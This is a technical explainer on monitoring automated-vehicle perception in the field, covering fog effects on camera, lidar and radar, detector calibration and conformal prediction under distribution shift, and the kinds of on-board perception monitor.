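# Automated vehicles in the field: measuring perception reliability, learning from fleet data, and deciding when to restrict or switch off a function

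## Why perception must be checked after a vehicle is on the road

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates based on a description of its surroundings, including where the lane runs, what stands or moves on it, and which space is free. Perception is the hardware and software that turn sensor data into that description. Developers test perception before release on recorded data, in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. The vehicle then drives for years through weather, roadworks and traffic that those tests only partly covered, and its perception makes errors there that nobody has yet counted.

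Driverless taxis already run in several cities in the United States and China, though mostly in warm places with clear weather, as Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues point out in *Fog-FWL* (2026). The first global regulations for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously after the sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

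### Who has to react

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, according to the roles of the human and the system. The table below follows the version in ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022).

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over at a failure or limit | Conditions of use |
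|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human | Human | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | Human and system together | Human | Human | Restricted |
| 2, partial | System | Human | Human | Restricted |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A human who stays ready to take over | Restricted |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Restricted |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unrestricted |

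The "conditions of use" are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the road, weather, speed and traffic conditions for which the developer specified the function. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance systems, which a human supervises throughout. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task.

For perception, the biggest difference is between levels 2 and 3. If a level 2 system misses a stopped car, the driver is supposed to see it and brake. At level 3 the driver may be reading, so the system has to detect that it is about to leave its ODD, or that it has failed, and request help in time, according to the role table in *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's summary. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without human help.

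In SAE International's scheme, a level describes an expected role, not how well anyone performs it. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control engaged is still the driver. The level applies to the engaged feature, so the same car can be at level 2 in town and level 3 on the motorway. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment, but it depends just as heavily on perception, and ISO 21448 covers it.

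### From sensor data to a plan

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) divides an automated driving system into perception, planning and control. Perception begins with the sensors. A camera records light, a lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, and a radar does much the same with radio waves but also measures relative speed. Detection software, usually a trained neural network, then marks the objects in each frame and gives each a class, a position and a confidence score. Tracking links detections of the same object across successive frames and estimates its path and speed. Fusion combines information from several sensors, before or after tracking depending on the design. The planner uses the result to choose the vehicle's path and speed.

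Information gets lost at every stage of perception, and later stages cannot recover it. A typical lidar passes on only the two or three strongest reflections per beam, so weaker ones never reach the detector. Detection can also be intermittent. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that detect an object only sporadically over a short video although the images hardly change. A tracker that needs several consecutive detections before it accepts an object will then accept it late.

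Five kinds of perception error affect the planner. If the system misses an object, the car drives on as if the road were clear. If it detects an obstacle that isn't there, the car brakes unnecessarily. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. Position errors do the most harm sideways, because an error of two metres can make another car appear to be in the next lane. Misclassification leads to wrong predictions. For example, a detector trained before electric scooters became common will generally label a scooter rider as a pedestrian, and the system will then predict that the rider will move at walking pace. Late detection reduces the distance left for braking by about 14 metres for every half second of delay at 100 km/h.

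How serious an error is depends on the situation. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network confuses an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop with a different sign that also orders them to stop, which creates no hazard. Classifying a person as road surface is far more serious than classifying a bus as a truck, yet common test scores may count the two errors equally. Czarnecki and Salay would therefore set requirements for each scenario, with a detection range, a bound on uncertainty and a time limit.

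They trace perceptual uncertainty to seven sources. Developers may define a concept such as "pedestrian" loosely, collect too few situations, or label the data inconsistently. Distance, occlusion or poor light in the scene may make the object hard to detect. The sensor has limited range and resolution, the trained model may have learned the wrong thing, and operation may differ from training, for instance because a sensor has slipped out of alignment. They think the scene, the sensor, the model and the match between operation and training need to be assessed in operation as well as during development. Laboratory testing alone seems unlikely to be enough for this.

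### A motorway function drives into fog

For example, a car with a level 3 motorway function that uses a camera, a radar and a lidar might be travelling at 100 km/h towards a fog bank in which a stationary car blocks the lane. If it starts braking half a second after detecting the stationary car and then decelerates at 5 m/s², it needs 91 metres to stop, 14 before braking starts and 77 during braking.

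*FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), defines visibility *V* as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. This gives *V* = ln(20)/α, where α is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which fog removes light per metre. The share of an object's own light that reaches the camera from distance *d* is exp(−α*d*), and light scattered by the fog makes up the rest of the image. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its return from range *R* is reduced by a factor of exp(−2α*R*). These formulas can be used to calculate how much of the object's light and the lidar return remains at 91 metres, the last point at which braking is still fully effective.

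| Fog | α per metre | Visibility | Camera contrast left at 91 m | Lidar return left at 91 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.018 | about 165 m | 19% | 3.8% |
| Moderate | 0.030 | 100 m | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Dense | 0.060 | 50 m | 0.4% | 0.002% |

These are signal strengths. The range at which a detector stops detecting the car depends on the receiver and the trained model, and may be shorter or longer than the visibility.

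Fog weakens the lidar signal returned by objects and also reflects light from close to the sensor. Ikeda and colleagues measured both effects with a fog machine in a car park. Their own lidar recorded the full received signal, so they could check where the reflection from a vehicle ranked among the peaks. When fog reduced an object's signal to 40 to 70% of its clear-air level, the object was among the three strongest peaks for 65.8% of the rays that should have hit it. When the signal fell below 40%, the share was 34.9%. A conventional lidar would have discarded the object's reflection in the remaining rays before any detector ran. The vehicles were only 10 to 20 metres away and the fog was artificial, so the percentages do not apply to a motorway, though the mechanism should.

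Fog affects radar less than it affects cameras and lidar. Fog droplets measure 1 to 40 micrometres, far smaller than the wavelength of 77 GHz radar, which is about 4 millimetres, so the waves pass almost undisturbed. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites real recordings from trucks in which radar detection stayed stable in fog and rain. In simulation, Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar improved the fusion of camera and lidar at every fog density, but they deliberately left the radar data free of fog effects, so this result depends on the assumption that fog does not affect radar.

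In the example, the radar may detect a lone echo at 91 metres while the camera shows grey and the lidar returns a cloud of points just ahead of the bumper. If fusion discards the echo, the system fails to detect the car. If fusion accepts the lidar cloud as an obstacle, the system brakes hard for an object that isn't there. If fusion waits for the camera to confirm the echo at 50 metres, the system detects the car late and the vehicle hits it at about 73 km/h.

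### When nothing is broken

A diagnostic would have reported no fault in any of these cases. Diagnostics compare a component with its design to find faults such as a broken wire, a dead laser, corrupted memory or a message that fails to arrive. The older standard ISO 26262 deals with hazards from such malfunctions. In the fog bank, the laser fires, the receiver counts light correctly, and the software selects the strongest peaks as its programmers intended.

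Sensor degradation is a loss of sensing quality through dirt, glare, fog, misalignment or ageing. A self-test detects some of it, but may miss ice covering half a lens because the camera itself still works. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design or the trained model that causes harm even though no component is broken. ISO distinguishes insufficiencies of specification, where the developers left something out, such as a rule for sudden fog banks, from performance insufficiencies, where the technology reaches its limit, such as the range of a sensor.

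ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, describes hazardous behaviour as the result of a chain of causes. A triggering condition, such as a fog bank, activates a functional insufficiency, such as a fusion network that gives too little weight to an object detected only by radar. The network then outputs an object list that omits a stationary car, and this error can lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. ISO accepts that a design that cannot cope with fog could be called faulty, but it separates functional insufficiencies from faults because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses deviations from it.

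*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can lead to different conclusions about the same case. A car with a level 2 function for hands-off driving is on a road that runs close to a motorway and resembles one. Perception wrongly places the car on the motorway, inside the operational design domain (ODD), so the system offers the function to the driver, who accepts. An analysis under ISO 26262 rated the case by severity, exposure and controllability and assigned it the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements, on the ground that the driver is responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability called for an assessment of the remaining risk. The function's use of perception is also circular, because it relies on perception to determine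 whether it is in conditions where it may rely on perception.

### What tests before release leave open

Road traffic varies practically without limit, so no test set can cover all of it. Even a specification that lists "fog" cannot list every density and shape of fog bank in every light. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch stress rare cases because a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent one with mild consequences.

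Simulation helps because engineers can produce fog whenever they need it, but it includes only the difficulties its designers thought of. For the FogDrive dataset, Panwar and colleagues generated about 133,000 frames, each in clear air and at three fog densities. They used a single extinction coefficient per density, and Ikeda and colleagues argue that models that apply the same fog to every ray cannot represent a fog bank that hides one object but leaves its neighbour visible. FogDrive also has no annotations for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

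Even a test set that matched the roads perfectly on the day of release would go out of date, because seasons and fashions change, new kinds of vehicle appear, and sensors age. After an update, kilometres driven with the old version are only limited evidence of how the new one will perform because, as Abrecht and colleagues note, two networks can achieve the same test score and have entirely different weaknesses. Repeated use of one test set also makes the scores unreliable, because information about it leaks into development.

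Testing before release is still needed. It finds the hazards that engineers can anticipate and supports an estimate of the risk from those they cannot, but they can find out whether that estimate was right only once vehicles are in operation. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase, which Abrecht and colleagues read as a requirement to monitor vehicles in the field to check the estimate and find new risks. ISO now lists that edition as due for revision.

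### Two loops, seconds and months

Perception is checked in the field in two loops that run at very different speeds. In the faster loop, a monitor inside the vehicle watches perception and reports when its output cannot be trusted. The system must then slow down, ask the human to take over, or stop. Abbaspour and colleagues outline such a rule for a system that checks its own operational design domain (ODD). The system computes a confidence value at least five times a second and, if the value drops below 0.80, triggers a driver alert and controlled braking within 100 milliseconds. They offer these numbers as a proof of concept, without test results.

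In the fog example, under the braking assumptions above, a car can stop within 50 metres only if it travels at 72 km/h or less. Slowing from 100 to 72 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes nearly four seconds and 93 metres. An alarm raised when the car is already in dense fog therefore comes too late, even if the monitor reacts instantly.

The manufacturer gathers recordings from across the fleet and looks for patterns, such as hard braking at the edge of fog banks. Engineers compare the recordings with reference truth, an independent record of what was really there. They can then collect more fog data, retrain the network and release new software, or narrow the operational design domain (ODD) so that the function is unavailable below a certain visibility. A restriction can reach the vehicles within days. New software takes longer, partly because a modified AI system must be re-approved before it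 returns to operation. Abbaspour and colleagues report that this is a requirement of ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

The slow loop can correct what the fast one misses, but only if some trace of the error reaches the manufacturer. A car that brakes hard or hands control to its driver leaves an obvious trace. If perception misses a stationary car on the hard shoulder with high confidence and the vehicle passes it without contact, there may be no alarm and nothing to trigger a recording. Fleets that operate mainly in clear-weather cities also gather little evidence about perception in fog.

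## Measuring the uncertainty of a single perception output

In the fog bank, sensor fusion had to accept or discard a single radar echo at 91 metres. If perception also supplied the probability that the echo was a car and the likely error in its position, the planner could begin slowing gently instead of choosing between full braking and none. Detectors attach a score to every object, but that score is not the probability that the detection is correct.

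### What a confidence score is

For each candidate bounding box, a detection network computes a number called a logit, ℓ, which can take any value. The sigmoid function, *s* = 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ)), converts it into a confidence score between 0 and 1, so a logit of 2.2 becomes a score of 0.9. Training raises the logit for boxes that match a labelled object and lowers it for the others. In use, the software keeps only the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) gives a default threshold of 0.25 for YOLOv8x, a widely used camera detector.

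This procedure does not guarantee that nine out of ten boxes with a score of 0.9 are real. A large network can learn to give scores close to 1 on the training images without being right as often on new ones. In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues also link the increase in network depth over the years to overconfidence, meaning scores that exceed the share of correct answers.

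Only boxes receive scores, so an uncertainty estimate attached to boxes also cannot flag an object that has no matching box. When Taylor and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.001, which let through about 150 boxes per frame, 11 to 18% of the labelled objects still had no matching box.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observation itself. At dusk, motion blur may smear a distant cyclist over a few pixels, and more training can't recover the lost detail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. If the training data came from cities without trams, the network may produce an arbitrary output the first time it encounters one, even if the image is sharp.

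More training data reduces uncertainty from missing knowledge but not from data noise. Reducing data noise takes a better sensor or a shorter distance to the object. In fog the two occur together, because the image carries less information and also looks unlike the clear-weather images used in training. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) argues that data noise is the more useful signal for a single detection because it remains informative even for a well-trained network. That argument is weaker for a car entering a new city, where missing knowledge may be the main problem.

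### How the estimates are computed

**Ensembles.** Developers train several networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each network processes the same camera image or lidar sweep and outputs its own list of boxes. Software groups the boxes that seem to belong to one object, averages their scores and positions, and calculates the spread. Suppose five networks score a shape at 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.15 and 0.10. The mean is 0.59 and the standard deviation is 0.38. Five scores of 0.59 would give the same mean with no spread. A wide spread suggests missing knowledge, because the training data did not determine what the networks should output, while five similar middling scores suggest an ambiguous image.

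Five networks need five times the memory and computation of one, but they can run in parallel, which is partly why Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) chose an ensemble of YOLOv5 detectors for real-time use in *SOTIF Entropy*. The method goes back to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, cited in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022).

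**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training. The network then processes the same frame several times, each time with different units switched off, and the software computes a mean and a spread as with an ensemble. Only one network has to be held in memory, but the computation grows with the number of passes, and Peng and colleagues note that dropout needs more passes than an ensemble needs members. On the laptop graphics card that Taylor and colleagues used, YOLOv8x took 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per frame. Six passes in sequence would take about a second, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 25 to 28 metres. A vehicle computer may be much faster, but six sequential passes would still take six times as long as one.

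Grouping the boxes can make both ensembles and dropout perform worse. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested six-member ensembles and six dropout passes on nuScenes, a public dataset of dense city traffic. Mean average precision, an accuracy score that combines missed objects and false alarms over all thresholds, fell from 38.3% for a single camera network to 36.9% with dropout and 33.2% with the ensemble. The confidence scores also became slightly less reliable. The grouping step had merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers, and doubling the number of passes or networks did not help. Earlier work had used KITTI, which has only three object classes, so its results may not carry over to crowded streets.

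**Single-pass methods.** Variance propagation estimates uncertainty from one frame in a single pass, instead of running the network repeatedly. It starts with an assumed amount of random noise inside the network and applies the error-propagation formulas from physics layer by layer to calculate a variance for each output. Henne and colleagues report results comparable to Monte Carlo dropout, but engineers have to work out propagation rules for every type of layer.

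Beemelmanns and colleagues measure familiarity instead. Their detectors represent each candidate object by 256 numbers before computing its class and box. After training, the researchers fit a probability density to the numbers for correctly detected training objects. The software then evaluates this density for each new candidate, and a low value means the candidate resembles little in the training data. On an A100, a data-centre processor, the calculation took 0.6 milliseconds for 300 candidates with a simple density model and 9 milliseconds with a more flexible one. Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag unfamiliar input, rely on similar quantities.

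**Predicted variance.** For box positions, the network can output a variance σ² next to each coordinate. The input is a single frame, and the extra cost is a few additional outputs in the last layer. Training minimises

*L* = (*x̂* − *x*)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where *x̂* is the predicted coordinate and *x* the labelled one. If the error is 0.5 metres, a stated σ of 0.5 metres gives a loss of −0.19, a σ of 2 metres gives 0.72, and a σ of 0.1 metres gives 10.2. Training therefore penalises false precision far more than caution, and the loss is lowest when σ equals the actual size of the error. The planner would receive a position such as "32 metres ahead, standard deviation 0.5 metres".

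Predicted variance, an idea that dates from 1994, mainly captures data noise. In the nuScenes test it worked much better than the sampling methods. Beemelmanns and colleagues compared how often the true centre of an object fell inside the stated interval with how often it should have, and averaged the gap over all interval sizes. For the camera network, the average gap was 4.4 percentage points with predicted variance and 28.9 with the ensemble.

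### Calibration and its error

A detector is calibrated when stated confidence agrees with the observed frequency of being right, so that about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, engineers match detections with reference truth, sort them into bins by score, and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) · |*p_b* − *c_b*|

Here *N* is the total number of detections, *n_b* the number in bin *b*, *c_b* their mean confidence and *p_b* the share of them that are real. If a bin has 1,000 detections with a mean confidence of 0.9, and 800 of them are real, the observed share is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. In a test of 5,000 detections, that bin holds a fifth of the total and adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the error.

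The result depends on how a correct detection is defined. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) requires the correct class and a box whose intersection with the labelled box exceeds half of their combined area. The nuScenes rule accepts a centre within two metres of the labelled one. When Beemelmanns and colleagues gave only partial credit for a displaced centre, the calibration error of their untreated camera detector rose from 8.6% to 27.2%. The second figure is the relevant one for a planner that must determine whether a car is in its lane.

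A small overall calibration error can also hide a large one in particular conditions. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 detections in the 0.9 bin come from clear days, of which 855 are real, and 100 come from fog, of which 45 are real. In total, 900 of the 1,000 are real, so the formula would give an error of zero for this bin, although only 45% of the fog detections are real.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, recalibrates a detector after training. It divides every logit by a single temperature *T*, which engineers fit on held-out labelled data. If all the detections in the first example had a score of exactly 0.9, their logit would be 2.197. A score of 0.8 has a logit of 1.386, so a temperature of 2.197/1.386 = 1.59 corrects the bin. The same temperature lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.95 and raises a score of 0.1 to 0.2, whether or not those scores needed correcting.

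Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the detections. If a shadow scored higher than a child before scaling, it still does afterwards, so no threshold will keep the child and drop the shadow. Scaling also cannot restore an object that never had a box, or apply one correction by day and another by night. On nuScenes, fitting a separate temperature for each class reduced the camera detector's calibration error from 8.6% to 5.3%. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from score to observed frequency instead of a single number, reduced it to 3.0%. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

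### Calibration in fog, at night and in a new city

These corrections assume that conditions on the road resemble those in the data used to fit them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection across different domains, describes how distribution shift can make scores too high or too low, by amounts that vary with the class and size of the object. Engineers then need labelled data from the new conditions to correct the scores, but they don't have it when a car first drives in those conditions.

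Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. They then tested the detectors, without adapting them, on real fog, rain, snow and night images from another dataset, ACDC. Results for three of the five appear below, with accuracy measured as mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Calibration error, clear day | Fog | Night | Accuracy, clear day | Fog | Night |
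|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.579 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

YOLO11m lost more than half its accuracy at night, while its calibration error fell slightly. The pedestrian results help explain why. When the detector reported a pedestrian, it was right 75% of the time by day and 74% at night, but it found only 36% of pedestrians at night, down from 55% by day. Calibration error is calculated only from the boxes the detector outputs, so the additional misses did not affect it, and a manufacturer that monitored only calibration would not have noticed the loss of accuracy.

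The other two detectors became less well calibrated in every adverse condition, so good calibration in one design is weak evidence of good calibration in another. DETR already performed poorly on clear days, so it is not a good representative of designs of its type. The dataset also changed along with the weather, and the fog images can't have been very hard, since two of the three detectors did slightly better on them than on the clear-day images.

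Beemelmanns and colleagues added simulated fog, snow, darkness and other disturbances to the same nuScenes scenes. The camera detector's calibration error after isotonic regression rose from 3.0% to 7.4%, close to the 8.6% on clean data before any correction. A lidar detector's error rose from 1.9% to 7.1%. They then added the familiarity measure described above to the calibration, so that two candidates with the same score could receive different corrections. Averaged over all disturbances, this lowered the errors only slightly, to 7.2% and 6.9%. The camera detector's error fell more in darkness, from 8.4% to 6.5%, but rose in fog, from 5.9% to 6.9%. The lidar detector's error also rose in fog. A method can therefore lower the average error over many kinds of shift but raise it in the condition a particular vehicle meets.

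To test performance in a new city, they trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and ran it in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The calibration error was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with familiarity added. Position uncertainty transferred less well. The gap between stated and observed intervals for object centres was 8.6 percentage points after temperature scaling, compared with 1.7 in the test that mixed both cities. Some of that difference may come from the smaller training set, but the result does not support their view that object geometry stays much the same from one city to another.

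Shift can also make probabilities too low. Taylor and colleagues trained a second model to turn the outputs of YOLOv8x into probabilities, so that a developer could set the threshold by weighing missed objects against false alarms. If one missed object is as bad as λ false alarms, a box is worth keeping when its probability is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. On BDD100K images not used for fitting, the calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. But in real fog photographs from the DAWN dataset, 17% of the boxes with probabilities near 9.1% were real, so the rule would have discarded boxes just below the limit that were worth keeping.

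### Conformal prediction

Calibration describes average behaviour and promises nothing about the next object. Split conformal prediction turns a detector's past errors into an interval with a guaranteed success rate. For the distance to a car, it works as follows:

1. Engineers set aside *n* labelled objects that the network has not trained on.
2. They record the absolute error of the predicted distance for each one and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
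3. They choose a permitted failure rate α and take the error at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the quantile *q*.
4. In use, the system reports the predicted distance plus or minus *q*.

With 999 objects and α = 0.1, the rank is 900. If the 900th error is 0.6 metres, every interval extends 0.6 metres to either side. The guarantee is

P(true distance lies in the interval) ≥ 1 − α.

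The guarantee holds for any network, though a poor one gets wide intervals. The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration objects and the new object carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it falls among the lowest 900 with 90% probability. In fog, new errors cluster at the high ranks, so exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Even with exchangeability, the guarantee covers only the average over all objects, so a system can meet a 90% target while failing on most distant pedestrians.

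A box in an image has four coordinates, and the intervals for all four have to hold at once. Ries and colleagues use the standard correction, which adds up the four failure rates. A failure rate of 10% per coordinate guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box, and a 90% guarantee needs a rate of 2.5% per coordinate. At 10% per coordinate, the intervals contained the whole box in 75% of cases on KITTI, 74% on BDD100K and 72% on CODA, a third driving dataset. But on BDD100K the enlarged box had an average overlap of only 43% with the object. A box that contains an object with that overlap has more than twice the object's area. Scaling *q* by the predicted variance gives easy objects narrow intervals and hard ones wide intervals. This raised the overlap to 46% on BDD100K and from 45% to 51% on CODA, while coverage fell by about two percentage points.

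Ries and colleagues present CODA as a test under distribution shift because the network was trained on BDD100K, but they seem to have drawn the calibration objects from CODA too. If so, the test shows that conformal prediction can work for a network in unfamiliar surroundings once labelled examples from those surroundings exist, but not what happens when a vehicle keeps using its old quantile in new conditions.

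Taylor and colleagues tested that case on missed objects. Their method, conformal risk control, chooses the confidence threshold instead of an interval width. It takes the highest threshold τ for which

(*n*/(*n* + 1)) · *R*(τ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

where *R*(τ) is the average share of objects missed in *n* calibration images. With 100 images and a budget of 20%, the measured share must not exceed 19.2%. A single threshold for all the DAWN images missed 25% of objects in fog and broke the 20% budget in 98% of 200 random splits. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% at night.

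A failed assumption can also make intervals too wide. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the future paths of road users in nuScenes, with a target coverage of 90%. A quantile calibrated on slow traffic covered 89.7% of slow paths but 99.8% of fast ones, because faster vehicles mostly drive straight on. Such wide intervals are safe but may make a planner brake unnecessarily. A quantile calibrated on fast traffic would presumably give intervals that are too narrow for slow traffic.

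### Attempts to restore the guarantee

The most direct fix is to calibrate separately for each condition. In the test by Taylor and colleagues, separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the share of missed objects between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. Separate thresholds also kept misses within the limit at night on BDD100K, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planner to use. The car must also detect which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather classifiers they tried could not reliably identify fog. The results come from a small university team using a detector trained on everyday photographs, so one trained on night driving should meet the same limit with far fewer false alarms.

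Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration examples that resemble the current situation. Taylor and colleagues summarise a test on artificial time series with abrupt changes, in which weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a target of 20%. The method's guarantee contains a term for the remaining difference between the calibration data and the current data. The size of that difference is unknown during driving, so the weights are informed guesses.

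Other variants are meant to work without knowing the condition. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data from the new conditions, which a fleet could supply in large amounts. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests three methods on changing mixtures of 26 domains. All three reached the target in every mixture, while the standard method missed it in some. However, the variant designed for the worst domain produced far larger prediction sets than necessary. Neither result shows how the methods would work on a moving vehicle. An online variant could widen its intervals after every miss and narrow them after every success, but it would need the true position soon after each prediction, which a car rarely obtains.

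### What deployed vehicles should record

Czarnecki and Salay propose tracking, during operation, the confidence of individual detections and how often inputs differ from the training data. Engineers can use low confidence values to find weaknesses in the model. The proposal doesn't specify exactly what a vehicle should store, but the results on shift suggest some answers.

Vehicles should store the raw logits, before temperature scaling, including those of boxes below the threshold. Engineers can then recompute calibration or test another threshold without running the network again. Each record should also identify the network version, calibration and threshold in use, because an update changes what a score means. It should include light, visibility, speed and location too, because without them engineers can't separate the 100 foggy detections in the earlier example from the 900 clear ones.

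The data volume is manageable on board. Each box has a class, a score, nine values for position, size and motion, and seven variances. These 18 numbers take 72 bytes at four bytes each. At 150 boxes per frame and ten frames a second, a vehicle produces about 390 megabytes an hour. Sending all of it from every vehicle would be expensive, so most vehicles could transmit only counts per score bin and condition and keep the details for short periods.

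Taylor and colleagues estimate the number of false alarms in a frame without labels by adding up 1 − *p* over all the boxes kept, where *p* is the calibrated probability, so ten boxes with a probability of 0.9 each give an estimate of one false alarm. The estimate is only as good as the calibration, and it does not count missed objects. Manufacturers should therefore also keep a random sample of ordinary driving from each condition, with the sensor data, and compare it with reference truth, since confident errors may not trigger a recording.

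## Detecting on board that perception has become unreliable

A detector's confidence scores give no warning when it misses an object completely, and they can stay high after conditions change. Developers therefore add a monitor to the vehicle. Because the monitor has no ground truth to check the detector's output against, it has to infer errors from indirect evidence, such as a blurred image or a disagreement between two sensors. The evidence it uses determines which errors it can find.

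### Six kinds of monitor

The simplest monitors use the raw signal and electronic status data to check whether the sensor is working properly, and output a fault code or a quality score. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues) lists built-in self-tests, checksums on messages and watchdog timers, which detect dead hardware and lost data. Software can also compare the brightness and noise of an image with what is normal for that camera. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), such checks work well for sensor defects and for changes in light and weather, but not for unfamiliar objects. For example, a sharp, well-lit image of an overturned lorry would pass all of them.

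Out-of-distribution detection compares the current input with the training data. One common tool is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on the training images, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests unfamiliar content, and the monitor raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. Other versions examine the perception network's internal values, as the familiarity measure in the nuScenes tests did. However, the perception network can process unfamiliar input correctly and sometimes makes errors on familiar input. Ferreira and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that tested whether these detectors could identify the network's actual errors, in which most of them gave many false alarms and missed many errors.

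Introspection uses a second model to predict those errors directly. Developers run the perception network on labelled data, mark where it fails, and train the second model to output a probability of error or an estimate of current accuracy. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman explain in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that the second model's input can be the raw sensor data, the network's intermediate values, its output or a mixture. One design predicts disengagements, when a test car gives up automated control, from recordings of earlier ones. The second model learns only from errors that somebody has recorded. Developers also have to recheck it, and probably retrain it, after every update of the perception network.

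A consistency check over time compares the object lists from the last few frames and flags any object that disappears and reappears, changes class or jumps further than it could have moved. It needs little computation, and the flagged frames are useful for training. But it cannot find an error that is the same in every frame, such as a parked car that the detector always misses.

Comparing sensors can reveal an obstacle that one of them persistently misses. If the camera network labels a patch of road as free and the lidar receives reflections from an obstacle there, one of them is wrong. The monitor outputs the location and size of the mismatch, but not which sensor caused it. Yatbaz and colleagues note that the method assumes enough of the outputs are correct to expose the wrong ones. It also works only for geometry, so a lidar can confirm that a sign is standing by the road but not which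 speed limit is printed on it.

The last kind uses radio to compare a car's perception with that of other vehicles and roadside sensors. Each participant broadcasts a list of its detected objects in a standard format called a collective perception message. If several vehicles and roadside units can observe the same stretch of road, a pedestrian there should appear in all their lists. The monitor matches and fuses the lists into a common model of the scene, then compares each vehicle's list with that model to find missed and false objects. In the fog example, a roadside radar could report the stationary car before the approaching vehicle reaches the fog bank.

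Castelino and colleagues propose this concept and plan to test it in simulation, but have no results yet. It doesn't help a car with no connected traffic nearby. Running the comparison on a roadside or cloud computer avoids taking computing power from perception, but the comparison can then use only the data that the car transmits, and the result may arrive too late.

### Telling a worn sensor from bad weather

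Scratches on a lens and rain both reduce contrast, but only the scratches need repair. In *Meets Expectations*, Borth, Tiemann and Barbini distinguish the two with a Bayes net, a graph that links causes to their effects and gives a probability for each link. The net compares the observed performance with the performance expected in the current conditions.

A small example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose one camera in 100 has a scratched lens. On dry roads, contrast is too low on 2% of trips with a clean lens and on 60% of trips with a scratched one. In rain, the figures are 50% and 80%. One dry trip with low contrast raises the probability of scratches from 1% to

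0.01 × 0.60 / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 23%,

and a second one raises it to 90%, if the trips are independent. Two rainy trips with low contrast raise it only to 2.5%, because the rain is enough to explain them.

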